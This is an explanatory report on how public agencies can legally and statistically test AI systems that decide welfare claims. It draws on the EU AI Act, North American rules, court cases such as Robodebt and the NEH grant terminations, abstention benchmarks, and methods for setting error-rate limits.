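FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists a separate deadline of 31 December 2030 for AI components of certain large EU databases, including those for visas and asylum.

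A high-risk system that was on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the Act's high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design has not changed. According to the amendment's recitals, the relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on the market or into service. An agency could therefore buy a product in 2029 that another agency had used since before the December 2027 cutoff, and still have until August 2030 to comply, provided the design had not changed significantly.

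Few agencies that use language models should count on this extra time, because suppliers replace their models often. The Act does not define a significant change in design, but replacing the model that produces every answer probably counts as one. If an agency starts using a system in March 2027 and the supplier retires its model in 2028, the full duties would apply that year. The agency could delay this by refusing the new model, but only while the supplier kept the old one running.

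The postponement also does not affect most of the law that binds agencies. National limits on automation, the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions and the three duties of administrative law all apply today. An agency that launches an untested system in early 2027 would break none of the postponed articles, but a court could still annul its decisions for overlooking relevant facts. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the legislators did not defer the transparency duties for systems that interact directly with people. An agency with a chatbot for claimants must therefore already make sure that claimants know they are talking to an AI system.

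The amended Act removes one obstacle to early testing. A new Article 4a lets providers and deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, not share them with other parties, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The article does not oblige deployers to look for bias. The Act also does not cover testing before a system goes into service, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The invented agency can therefore run closed claims through a candidate system now without triggering the Act's duties, although data protection law still governs how it uses the files.

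### Canada and the United States

The Canadian Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is shorter than the AI Act and took effect earlier, in 2019. It binds federal departments and covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Before putting a system into production, a department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels according to how severe and lasting its effects could be. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two upper levels.

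Before launch, the department must test the data and the model for unintended bias and other factors that could unfairly affect the outcome. From the second level up, qualified experts must also review the system, and the department must publish their review or a plain-language summary, which a claimant's lawyer can read before the first refusal. The AI Act has no comparable requirement for benefits systems, whose providers assess their own compliance.

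The American rules address testing by the agency itself most directly. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, applies to federal agencies, so it does not cover the state systems in Nevada and Colorado. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A model that only summarises files might fall outside that definition, for much the same reason that it might fall outside the AI Act.

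For high-impact uses, an agency must complete an impact assessment and test the system before deployment in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use. An agency without access to the source code, the model or the data must still test the system, for example by querying it and observing the answers, or by giving the vendor test cases and obtaining the results. The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt these practices and requires them to stop using systems that do not comply, although an agency's chief AI officer may grant a written waiver.

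A European agency that is only a deployer has no such express duty under the AI Act, but it can use the same method. It needs closed claims, officials who can decide the right outcome for each, and permission to run the claims through the system. It will also have to set its own maximum error rate, since neither the Canadian directive nor the American memorandum sets one.

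## Checking that the system applies the right legal test

Before an agency counts a system's errors, it should find out which rule the system applies. If that rule differs from the statute, the system will decide claims wrongly wherever the two lead to different outcomes, and repeating or rewording those claims will not reveal the fault. Officials can do part of the check without running the system, by writing out the legal test and comparing the system's instructions with it. They then run the system on reference cases, including the kinds of claim that a wrong rule would decide incorrectly.

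### Writing the test as a list of elements

A legal officer first breaks the provision into elements, the separate conditions that a claim must meet. Suppose the invented agency's statute pays benefit to people who resigned if they had earned enough, are available for work and left for good cause. The courts have added that bad working conditions amount to good cause if a reasonable person would have left over them and the claimant first gave the employer a fair chance to improve them, unless complaining would have been pointless. For the care worker who resigned over staffing on the night shift, the list looks like this:

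| Element | Facts that settle it | What her file contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Enough earnings in the base period, **or** in the alternative base period | Wages in both periods | Wages for the first period only |
| 2. **And** available for work | Her statement, and anything that contradicts it | Her statement |
| 3. **And** conditions over which a reasonable person would leave | How short the shift was, how often, and with what effect | "Too few staff" |
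| 4. **And** a fair chance for the employer to improve them | What she reported, to whom and when | "Reported twice", without dates |
| 5. **Unless** complaining would have been pointless | How the employer treated earlier complaints | Nothing |

The words that join the conditions, such as "or", matter as much as the conditions. In most of the faulty refusals that federal auditors found, California's agency had mishandled the "or" in the first row.

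The statute rarely supplies the whole list. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a worker in Colorado who quit after a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. The pay cut must have been unreasonable, and the worker must have objected to it. Officials use the state's internal guide to judge whether the cut was unreasonable, considering whether it applied to everyone in the same class of work, the employer's finances and whether colleagues accepted it. An agency with a guide like that already has most of its list, but a lawyer should check that the guide still matches the law.

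The list should also state what the law prescribes when officials have tried to establish a fact and failed, since statutes differ on who bears the risk of missing proof. This rule applies only after that attempt, so if the file has no dates for the care worker's complaints, someone should ask her for them before an official refuses her for lack of proof.

### Comparing the instructions with the list

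The agency then collects everything that influences the model's decisions: the prompt (the standing instruction it receives with each claim), the guidance the system retrieves, any sample decisions, and the forms or summaries that present the facts. An official checks that the instructions include every element of the legal test, and that every instruction that can affect the outcome is based on one of those elements.

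Suppose the agency writes in its draft prompt that an employee has good cause "if the employer broke the law". If the night shift was dangerously short of staff but still met the legal minimum, the model would refuse the care worker's claim based on a requirement that is not in the statute. An official comparing the prompt with the list would notice this in minutes, but a test on a few hundred claims could miss it if few of the claimants had left their jobs over lawful but intolerable conditions.

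In 2025, two US government employees used a ChatGPT prompt that bore no relation to the statute while choosing which grants the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) should cancel. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office created that year to cut federal spending. The NEH terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that April. McMahon (2026) describes the selection process in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. NEH staff had already rated the grants for links to "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) and related subjects. One of the two employees, Justin Fox, took grants that the staff had marked "not applicable", gave ChatGPT the short description of each from a spreadsheet, and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in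 under 120 characters.

Fox gave ChatGPT no definition of DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how it understood the term. Neither man read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building codes, and for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses.

The question did not include any part of a legal test. The NEH's founding statute directs it to support work that reflects, among other things, the culture of minority, rural and tribal communities, so a "yes" could count against a grant for serving a purpose Congress had written into the law. The statute also lists the possible consequences for a recipient who substantially fails to fulfil the purposes of an award, but the prompt did not cover such failures.

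Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the grant holders on 7 May 2026, on three grounds:

- The terminations violated the First Amendment, because the government had selected grants by viewpoint.
- They violated the equal protection component of the Fifth Amendment.
- They were ultra vires, meaning beyond the government's legal powers, because DOGE officials had decided which grants to end without any statutory authority to do so.

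*American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, adds that the judge permanently barred the government from giving effect to the terminations and that the NEH has begun restoring the grants.

McMahon rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT, and not the government, was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. The SDNY Blog quotes the passage, which calls ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. An agency should therefore expect to answer for a model's classification as it would for an official's.

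None of the three holdings depended on how often ChatGPT misread a description. The terminations would have been just as unlawful if it had identified DEI perfectly. The prompt and the answers also became evidence, and ACLS, the lead plaintiff, lists the spreadsheet of ChatGPT's output among the court exhibits. Anyone who writes a prompt for an agency should therefore assume that a judge will read it.

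### When the data replace the fact that matters in law

Instructions can list every element of the legal test correctly and still substitute a fact that is easier to establish for the one the law makes relevant. Two scandals over social benefits show how this happens. Neither involved a language model, but a model given the same instructions and data could repeat both mistakes.

Australian law bases unemployment benefit on what a person earns in each fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government compared benefit records with annual income figures from the tax office. If people did not supply payslips, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights. For example, a man might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose his job and claim benefit for the other half. His annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight.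 The system would count A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights when he earned nothing, and would calculate a debt.

Averaging income gives the right answer for someone whose pay stays the same all year, so a test on people with steady jobs would have found no errors. But most people who claim unemployment benefit have had a recent change in income.

In 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that it had no lawful basis for a debt calculated in this way. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. Comparing the rule with the statute is useful only if the person who does it can stop the launch. According to the royal commission that reported in 2023, government lawyers had made this comparison and advised in 2014, before the scheme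 began, that averaging did not fit the legislation.

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to adults with "insufficient means". The regulations define this as having no income or financial support, with a threshold of R624 a month. The social security agency checked this automatically with applicants' banks. Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, found that the check treated every deposit as income. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that a deposit might be a loan or money held for someone else. A woman who earns R300 a month from casual work and receives R500 to pass on to her sister would have R800 in deposits and lose the grant for that month.

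Judge Leonard Twala, of the High Court in Pretoria, held that "income" means money received regularly from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means other regular money that benefits the recipient and that they have a legal right to receive. Under these definitions, the woman's income is R300 and she qualifies. The judge saw nothing wrong with asking applicants about gifts and other help, as long as the agency did not count anything the definitions exclude.

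The agency also searched government databases for applicants' names. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable because nobody updated them regularly. People were still listed as insured or as taxpayers long after they had stopped being either. Twala declared the provisions behind the bank check and the database check invalid.

The judgment is not final. On appeal, the government warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November. Meanwhile, about 8 million people receive the grant. An agency whose system relies on a contested legal interpretation like this one should mark every reference case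 that depends on it, so that it can quickly relabel those cases if a higher court disagrees.

Officials can look for such substitutions before launch by writing down, for each element, which piece of data the system will use and then describing a person for whom the data and the legal fact differ.

| Fact that matters in law | Data the system uses | Person for whom they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight | Annual income divided by 26 | Someone who worked half the year |
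| Regular income | All deposits in the account | Someone who borrowed money for a funeral |
| Present employment | A name in a database | Someone who left after the last update |
| Reason for resigning | The box ticked on the form | The care worker, who ticked "personal reasons" and explained herself underneath |

Each person in the last column should become a reference case.

### Building the reference cases

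Most reference cases should come from real closed files, because invented claims tend to be tidier than what people actually send in. Officials draw some at random and add others deliberately to cover rare situations. They should keep the two groups apart, because only the random files can show how often the system will be wrong in ordinary use. (How many files that takes is a statistical question.)

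The old outcome is an unreliable label. The invented agency's officers were wrong in 6% of claims, and a system that copied all their mistakes would get a perfect score against their decisions. An old decision that survived an appeal can still be wrong. In South Africa, the applicants told the appeal court that 99% of appeals against refusals of the grant had failed (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). But the regulations barred people from submitting new evidence, so anyone wrongly excluded by an outdated database had little chance of proving it.

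The agency should therefore have each file decided afresh:

1. A clerk restores the file to the state it was in on the day of the decision, and removes the outcome, the officer's notes and anything that arrived later. Otherwise the model may simply find the answer in the file.
2. Two qualified officials decide the claim separately, without seeing the old outcome, each other's answer or the model's. For every element they record whether the claim meets it, fails it or lacks a fact.
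3. A senior lawyer resolves any differences and records what each official first decided and why they differed.

Suppose two officials label 200 files and agree on 180. In eight of the other 20, one official had overlooked a document, and the lawyer can settle the answer. In the remaining 12, they disagree about whether the claimant had good cause, and the lawyer concludes that either outcome would be lawful. The system gets nine of the 180 agreed files wrong, an error rate of 5%. It also gets four of the eight files the lawyer settled wrong, which raises the rate to nearly 7% (13 of 188). An agency that excluded every file its officials disagreed on would remove some of the hardest claims from the test and report the lower figure.

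The 12 contested files belong in a separate group. They show where the law leaves room for judgement, so an answer that differs from one official's view is not a legal error. If most of the disagreements concern the same element of the test, the agency should leave that element to an official.

Two officials who learned the job from the same manual will share its mistakes, so they may agree on a wrong answer. A lawyer from outside the unit should also take a sample of the files on which they agreed and check it against the statute and recent judgments.

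The agency should score the system's finding on each element of the legal test, as well as the outcome. If the system refuses a claimant for low earnings when she had earned enough but was unavailable for work, the outcome is right but the legal ground is wrong. She might then waste her appeal on proving her wages. The agency should also check any provision or judgment the system cites, since models sometimes invent case law.

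### Boundary cases and changes in the law

Randomly chosen files rarely fall right at a legal limit, so officials have to write some borderline cases themselves, usually by altering a real file. If the law requires earnings of at least €5,000, they test €4,999, €5,000 and €5,001. A system that refuses the €5,000 claim has applied "more than" instead of "at least". Deadlines need the same kind of test, as does every "or" and "unless" in the list. For example, one test claim should fail on the base period and pass on the alternative one.

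A vague term has no exact limit, but officials can still write a series of versions of the same file. In one version of the care worker's file, she never complained. In the next, she complained on the day she left, and in others she complained once or twice in the preceding months. Two officials each mark where in the series the outcome should change. If their marks differ, the model should pass claims that fall between them to an official.

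Changes in the law need their own test cases because a model may have learned the old rule in training. Many systems retrieve the current provisions from a collection and give them to the model with each claim, but the collection may be out of date or contain two undated versions of the same provision. Suppose the earnings minimum rises to €5,400 for claims made from 1 July. The agency should run the same claim, with earnings of €5,200, dated 30 June and then 1 July, and check that the system approves the first and refuses the second. A system that has replaced the old figure with the new one will also refuse the June claim, which is valid. Officials should add a pair like this whenever parliament amends the rule or a court reinterprets it, and run it before the change takes effect if they can.

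### Files with missing facts

Many claims cannot be decided until more facts are available. In these cases the system should defer, which means declining to decide and listing the missing facts. In the Colorado trial by Magesh and colleagues, officials sought more facts in 87% of claims. Most legal benchmarks for AI models contain no such cases, so a high score on them does not show whether a system defers when it should.

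Afane and colleagues at Stanford University built a test with Colorado's labour department. They wrote 250 questions on the state's unemployment law, based on the material used to train its officials. Of these, 56% lacked between one and four critical facts, so the right answer was "inconclusive". The rest were complete. They gave the same statutes and official guidance to four systems: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about documents. They ran all four with a standard prompt, then ran the first three again with stricter instructions to withhold a decision if critical information was missing, name the missing facts and assume nothing unstated.

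| Share of right answers | Complete files, standard prompt | Missing facts, standard prompt | Complete files, stricter prompt | Missing facts, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | not tested | not tested |

With the standard prompt, the systems were right on average in only 15% of the cases with missing facts. A single gap was the hardest to notice: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM deferred in 7% of those cases. The wrong answers could also be harsh. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. (Michigan's automated fraud system, which falsely accused over 20,000 people, also decided without enough evidence.)

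The standard prompt partly explains this result, because it told the systems to give a "clear determination" without mentioning that they could defer. But a busy official might well write the same instruction, and the systems followed it.

The stricter prompt helped all three models defer when files were incomplete, but its effect on complete files varied. GPT-5.2 tripled its score on incomplete files but fell from 85% to 68% on complete ones, because it now deferred on claims it could have decided. Gemini 3 lost only two points on complete files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on both kinds, yet still got more than half of the incomplete files wrong. The team also tried five established prompting techniques on GPT-5.2 with the stricter prompt, such as having several copies of the model debate the answer, and its score on incomplete files dropped from 90% to between 49% and 64%.

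A checklist method that the team calls SPEC worked best. It splits the job into stages, all of which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system first retrieves the relevant law and guidance. One stage turns them into a list of requirements without assessing the claim. The next compares each requirement with the facts, and either quotes the passage that satisfies it or marks it as unaddressed. A third reviews this work and assesses whether any remaining gap could change the outcome. The system decides the claim only if none could. SPEC was right in 89% of complete cases and 89% of incomplete ones. When the team merged the review into the comparison, the score on incomplete cases fell to 70%. An agency that has already listed the legal requirements could supply the checklist itself, which would remove one source of error.

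SPEC's error rate of 11% is still nearly twice that of the invented agency's officers, although some of its errors are needless deferrals, which delay a claim without refusing it. Its lead over GPT-5.2 with the stricter prompt may also be smaller in practice than on the test set, where it was nine points. If 87% of files lacked facts, GPT-5.2 with that prompt would be right in about 87% of all cases, against SPEC's 89%. Afane and colleagues expect SPEC's lead to be larger in practice, because real files are incomplete more often than theirs. That is true of its lead over the standard prompt.

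A system that deferred every case would also score 87% on that mix. An agency should therefore never accept a single overall score for a test that includes incomplete files. It needs both the share of incomplete files that the system wrongly decided and the share of complete files that it needlessly deferred.

The study covers one state's law, and the team created its gaps by withholding facts from complete scenarios. Real files are messier. If the care worker says she complained twice and her employer says she quit without cause, an official has to decide whether that is a contradiction or just an incomplete answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also released newer models since the study. These may defer more readily, but an agency should not assume so. Afane and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, AbstentionBench, in which larger models were no better at declining to answer and extra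 training in reasoning made them worse at it.

The team published its questions but could not publish Colorado's guide, and an agency elsewhere needs cases under its own law anyway. The agency can make these by removing the facts for one legal element at a time from its complete reference cases. It can also add real files that officials had to send back with questions. If the care worker's file no longer mentions her two complaints, the system should ask whether she raised the problem with her employer. If it defers the decision but asks for her payslips instead, the agency should count that as a failure, because she would send them, wait, and still not have answered the question her claim depends on.

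## How many test cases are needed and what error rate to accept

If the invented agency runs a system on 299 randomly chosen reference cases and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the system gets fewer than 1% of claims wrong. The supplier may be tempted to call the system error-free, but with 50,000 claims a year, it could still get up to 500 people's claims wrong.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting n random claims all right is (1 − p)^n. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of 299 right answers in a row is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. To find the highest error rate compatible with any error-free test, the agency solves

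(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 cases, 3 divided by n is close enough.

Demanding a perfect score would be poor policy, though. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, far better than the officers' 6%, would process 299 claims without a mistake only 22% of the time. Most agencies will see some errors and need a formula that allows for them.

### The range around an error rate

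Twelve errors in 400 cases is an error rate of 3%, but another 400 cases would probably have given a slightly different figure. A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the result. The Wilson interval suits small error rates. For x errors in n cases, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between the two values of

(x + z²/2 ± z × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) ÷ (n + z²)

The interval here is (13.92 ± 6.96) ÷ 403.84, or 1.7% to 5.2%. At those rates, between about 860 and 2,600 people a year would get a wrong decision. The 95% means that if the agency drew many samples of 400 and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

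Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, the Wald interval, which here gives 1.3% to 4.7%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, compared several methods on simulated data and found the Wald interval among the least accurate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that its width shrinks to zero when a system makes no mistakes, so even a perfect score on 20 questions would imply an error rate of exactly zero, with no uncertainty. For tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one.

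Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases:

| Cases | Errors | 95% interval | Wrong decisions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 1.0% to 8.5% | 510 to 4,230 |
| 400 | 12 | 1.7% to 5.2% | 860 to 2,600 |
| 1,600 | 48 | 2.3% to 4.0% | 1,140 to 1,980 |

The number of test cases needed hardly depends on the size of the caseload, as long as the sample is a small part of it. In most American states, auditors check at least 480 paid unemployment claims a year and 150 refusals of each of three types, according to the Labor Department's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*. California's auditors examined 134 of some 157,000 refusals for insufficient earnings in the year to June 2023, and estimated that 25.6% were improper, plus or minus 7.8 percentage points. That is a wide range, from about 28,000 to 52,000 improper refusals, but even the lower end is alarming.

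### What counts as a separate case

These formulas assume that the cases are independent. If the agency runs 100 files four times each, it has 100 cases, not 400, because the model will probably repeat an error it makes on a file. The same problem arises, less severely, when forty claims come from one factory closure. Anglin found that intervals for related texts are accurate only if the analyst reduces the sample size to allow for the overlap. A common correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases in each cluster and r is the correlation between them. With 400 claims in clusters of four and a correlation of 0.5, the agency has the equivalent of 160 independent claims.

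The test files must also resemble the ones the system will handle. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on questions outside it. A narrow interval calculated from last year's files is a poor guide to accuracy on next year's claims if the law or the labour market has changed in between.

An average can also hide a type of claim that the system handles badly. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six models on insurance claims. One of them, Kimi-K2.6, correctly decided whether to pay in 87% of car claims but only 70% of medical claims. The error rate also depended on what counted as an error. The six models correctly decided whether to pay in 74% to 80% of claims, but got both the decision and the amount right in 48% to 73%. A benefits agency should therefore decide before the test whether paying the wrong amount counts as an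 error.

### Small groups need extra cases

A random sample of 400 claims will include about 20 from people who write in a minority language. Even if the system gets all 20 right, the formula for error-free tests gives an upper limit of 14% on its error rate for this group, so up to about 350 of the agency's 2,500 minority-language claimants could get a wrong decision each year. A system that was wrong in 12% of their claims, twice the officers' rate, would get all 20 right about 8% of the time.

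The agency should therefore draw more files from this group than its share of the caseload, perhaps 300, and correct for the extra files when it calculates the overall error rate. Suppose the system makes 11 errors in 380 majority-language files (2.9%) and 30 in 300 minority-language files (10%). Adding these up gives 41 errors in 680 files, or 6%. But the minority-language group makes up only 5% of claimants, so the overall rate should be calculated as 95% of 2.9% plus 5% of 10%, or about 3.25%. Checking whether the system treats the groups equally requires a separate comparison.

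### Comparing the model with the officers

The 400 reference cases come from closed files, so the agency can also check how often its officers got them wrong at the time. Suppose they made 24 errors and the model made 12, including two on the same claims:

| | Officers right | Officers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 366 | 22 |
| Model wrong | 10 | 2 |

The usual method for such paired results is McNemar's test, which uses only the 32 claims that one side got right and the other got wrong. The other 368 "carry no information about a difference", as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains in its own comparison of models. If the officers and the model were equally prone to error, each of the 32 claims would be like a coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 10, in either direction:

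p = 2 × [C(32,0) + C(32,1) + … + C(32,10)] ÷ 2^32 = 0.0501

C(32,k) is the number of ways to choose k claims from 32. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if p is below 0.05, so this result is not quite significant.

A different version of the same test would reverse the conclusion. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split (here 0.015) from the exact p-value and gives 0.035. They compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. The mid-p version's false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in any of them, while the exact version was so strict that it would often miss real differences. Their advice is sound, but the agency must choose the version before it sees the results, so that it can't pick whichever gives the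 answer it wants.

Even with the more favourable version, the agency has weak evidence that the model would halve its errors. The model made half as many errors as the officers, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.26 to 0.96, so the true reduction could be as large as 74% or as small as 4%. (The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(32 ÷ (24 × 12)), or one third.) A 4% reduction would avoid about 120 of the agency's 3,000 wrong decisions a year, while halving them would avoid 1,500. The agency can say only that the model probably makes fewer errors than its officers.

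The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant difference as proof that the model is as good as the officers. A test on 30 claims would rarely show a significant difference, even if a real one existed. An agency that wants to show the model is no worse must first state how much worse would matter, and then test enough claims to rule out a difference that large.

### Is it enough to match the officers?

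One can reasonably argue for accepting a system that is only as accurate as the people it assists. Rejecting it would not reduce the number of wrong decisions, and claimants would lose whatever time it saves. Someone with no income may care a great deal about waiting two days instead of six weeks. Demanding more proof can also do harm. If the model really would make 1,500 mistakes a year instead of 3,000, each month of further testing means about 125 more wrong decisions.

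The agency should compare the model with its officers on the same files, not with a published error rate. Published rates may make existing administration look easy to match, but they are a bad measure of how well officials decide. NAO's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that in 2024-25 the UK's public spending auditor qualified the benefit department's accounts for the 37th year because of fraud and error. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that the department paid the wrong amount on 24 in 100 claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. It overpaid 8.5% of its spending on that benefit, and attributes 6.8 percentage points of this to fraud and only 0.8 to official error. A model that reads the same form as an officer can't detect undeclared wages either.

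A more serious objection is that a model repeats its mistakes. Suppose the agency has 50 officers, and one wrongly believes that working conditions that meet the legal minimum can never be good cause for resigning. That officer will wrongly refuse about one in fifty such claims. A model with the same misunderstanding could refuse all of them, including the care worker's. If such claims make up 0.5% of the caseload, that is 250 people a year. A random sample of 400 cases would contain two such claims on average, and none 13% of the time, so the flaw could easily go unnoticed among the 12 errors.

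A flaw that an automated system repeats is easier to repair than the scattered mistakes of 50 officers, which follow no common pattern. The agency can correct the flaw once and search its records for everyone affected. This helps only if someone finds the flaw and the agency reopens the old decisions. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for about four years before the government admitted its flaw.

The agency should require clearly fewer wrongful refusals from the system than its officers make, because the system may repeat the same mistake across many cases. For wrongful grants, it could accept an error rate equal to that of its officers. If the agency knows that the system refuses every claim of a certain valid type, it has to correct the system or give those claims to officers, however low the overall error rate.

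### Setting separate limits before the test

American food aid shows the risk of relying on a single limit. Congress set a threshold of 6% for wrong payments, and USDA (2026), the federal agriculture department, reports a national rate of 10.62% for 2025. States at or above the threshold will pay 5% to 15% of the cost of benefits, in most cases from October 2027. But APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026) points out that the rate does not cover refused applications. A state could therefore reduce its financial risk by refusing people whose claims look doubtful.

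The federal government measures errors in refusals, suspensions and terminations separately from payment errors. The national rate for these errors was 44.52% in 2023, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Case and Procedural Error Rates* (2024), although this includes late action and unclear letters as well as wrong outcomes. New Mexico sets error-rate goals in advance of 6% for payments and 1% for refusals and closures, according to New Mexico HCA's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report*.

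The invented agency can do the same. Assume that 40,000 of its 50,000 claimants are entitled to benefit, and that it considers a wrongful refusal five times as harmful as a wrongful grant. Here are its officers and two candidate systems, both with an error rate of 3%:

| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | Total errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 11,000 |
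| System A | 1,300 | 200 | 1,500 | 6,700 |
| System B | 300 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,700 |

The number five is a judgement about harm and reversibility, not the result of a formula, and a senior official should sign it before the test. A refused claimant loses income at once, and O'Rourke notes that even someone who wins an appeal has to find the rent while waiting. A wrongful grant mainly costs the public money, but it should be given more weight if the agency reclaims what it has paid.

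The weighted total is useful for comparing systems, but a system that makes too many errors of one kind can still score well by making few of the other. The agency therefore also limits each kind of error. A system may refuse at most 2% of entitled claimants, compared with the officers' 5%, and may grant benefit to at most 10% of those who are not entitled, which is the officers' own rate. Neither system passes, because System A refuses 3.25% of entitled claimants and System B grants benefit to 12% of those who are not entitled. System B is a much better starting point, and it might pass if officers checked its more doubtful grants.

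In a real test, the agency doesn't know the true rates, so it should require the upper end of the interval to be below the limit. A small test makes this hard even for a good system. The table shows how many wrongful refusals the 2% limit allows, and how often a system that wrongly refuses only 1% of entitled claimants would pass:

| Entitled claimants in the test | Wrongful refusals allowed | Chance that the system passes |
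|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 11 | 70% |
| 2,000 | 27 | 95% |

To get 2,000 entitled claimants, the agency needs about 2,500 randomly chosen files. If two officials each spend half an hour on every file, labelling takes 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's time. That is expensive, but officers working at the same pace spend ten times as long on a single year's claims. An agency that can't afford it could test fewer files and accept a higher risk of rejecting a good system, but it should not raise the limit.

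### Leaked cases and repeated tuning

A system can also score well because it has had access to the test cases or their answers. The supplier may have trained the model on files the agency sent for a demonstration, or the training data may have included published appeal rulings. A system with internet access might look up the ruling during the test. According to ExecutiveGov, draft guidance from NIST treats whether to allow internet access as a particularly consequential choice, because such access can contaminate the results.

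The agency can reduce this risk by testing the system without internet access, on unpublished files closed after the supplier delivered it. The agency can also compare the error rate on those files with the rate on older, published ones. If the system does much better on the published files, it may have memorised them, although a change in the law or in the mix of claims could also explain the gap.

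The agency's own staff can unintentionally spoil a test just as thoroughly. Suppose they try 20 versions of the prompt on the same 400 cases and keep the best one. If all 20 have a true error rate of 6% and their errors are unrelated, each version will make 24 errors on average, but the one with the fewest will typically make only about 16. The team would then report an error rate of 4% for a prompt that is no better than the rest. Real prompts tend to fail on some of the same cases, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

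The remedy is to divide the reference cases at random into two parts before anyone starts tuning. The team can use one part as often as it likes. Someone outside the team, such as the internal auditor, withholds the other part and runs the finished system on it once. If the system fails and the team studies those errors to improve it, the withheld cases no longer provide an independent test, and the next attempt needs new ones. The agency should therefore label enough files at the start for at least two final tests.

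## Testing whether the outcome changes when nothing relevant has changed

The tests described so far run each reference case once, with one wording and one document order. If the care worker had filed a day later, or described the night shift in different words, the system might have decided her claim differently, and the error rate would not show it. Because administrations have a duty to treat like cases alike, they also need invariance tests, in which a tester changes something legally irrelevant, or nothing at all, and checks that the outcome stays the same.

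The imagined system that refuses everyone who resigned would pass all of these tests. The agency should therefore pair each one with a directional test, in which the tester changes a legally relevant fact and expects the outcome to change as the law says. If the care worker's complete file entitles her to benefit, the pairs could look like this:

| What varies | Change that should not affect the outcome | Similar change that should lead to a refusal |
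|---|---|---|
| The run | Run the same file ten times | State that she never complained, and run that file ten times |
| Wording | "Reported it twice" becomes "raised it with my manager on two occasions" | "Reported it twice" becomes "twice thought about reporting it" |
| Order | The employer's reply comes before her statement | Her complaints come after her resignation |
| Detail | She mentions her dog | She mentions that she is travelling until spring and can't work |
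| Length and polish | A lawyer rewrites her statement | The lawyer's version concedes that the shift was fully staffed |
| Language | She writes in the minority language | She writes in the minority language that she never complained |
| Scan quality | Her payslips arrive as a crooked photograph | The crooked photograph shows earnings below the minimum |

Two officials should first confirm that each change has the legal effect the tester intends. The system passes a pair only if it decides both the original and the changed file correctly. Under this rule, a system that always refuses scores zero, and one that guesses passes about a quarter of the pairs.

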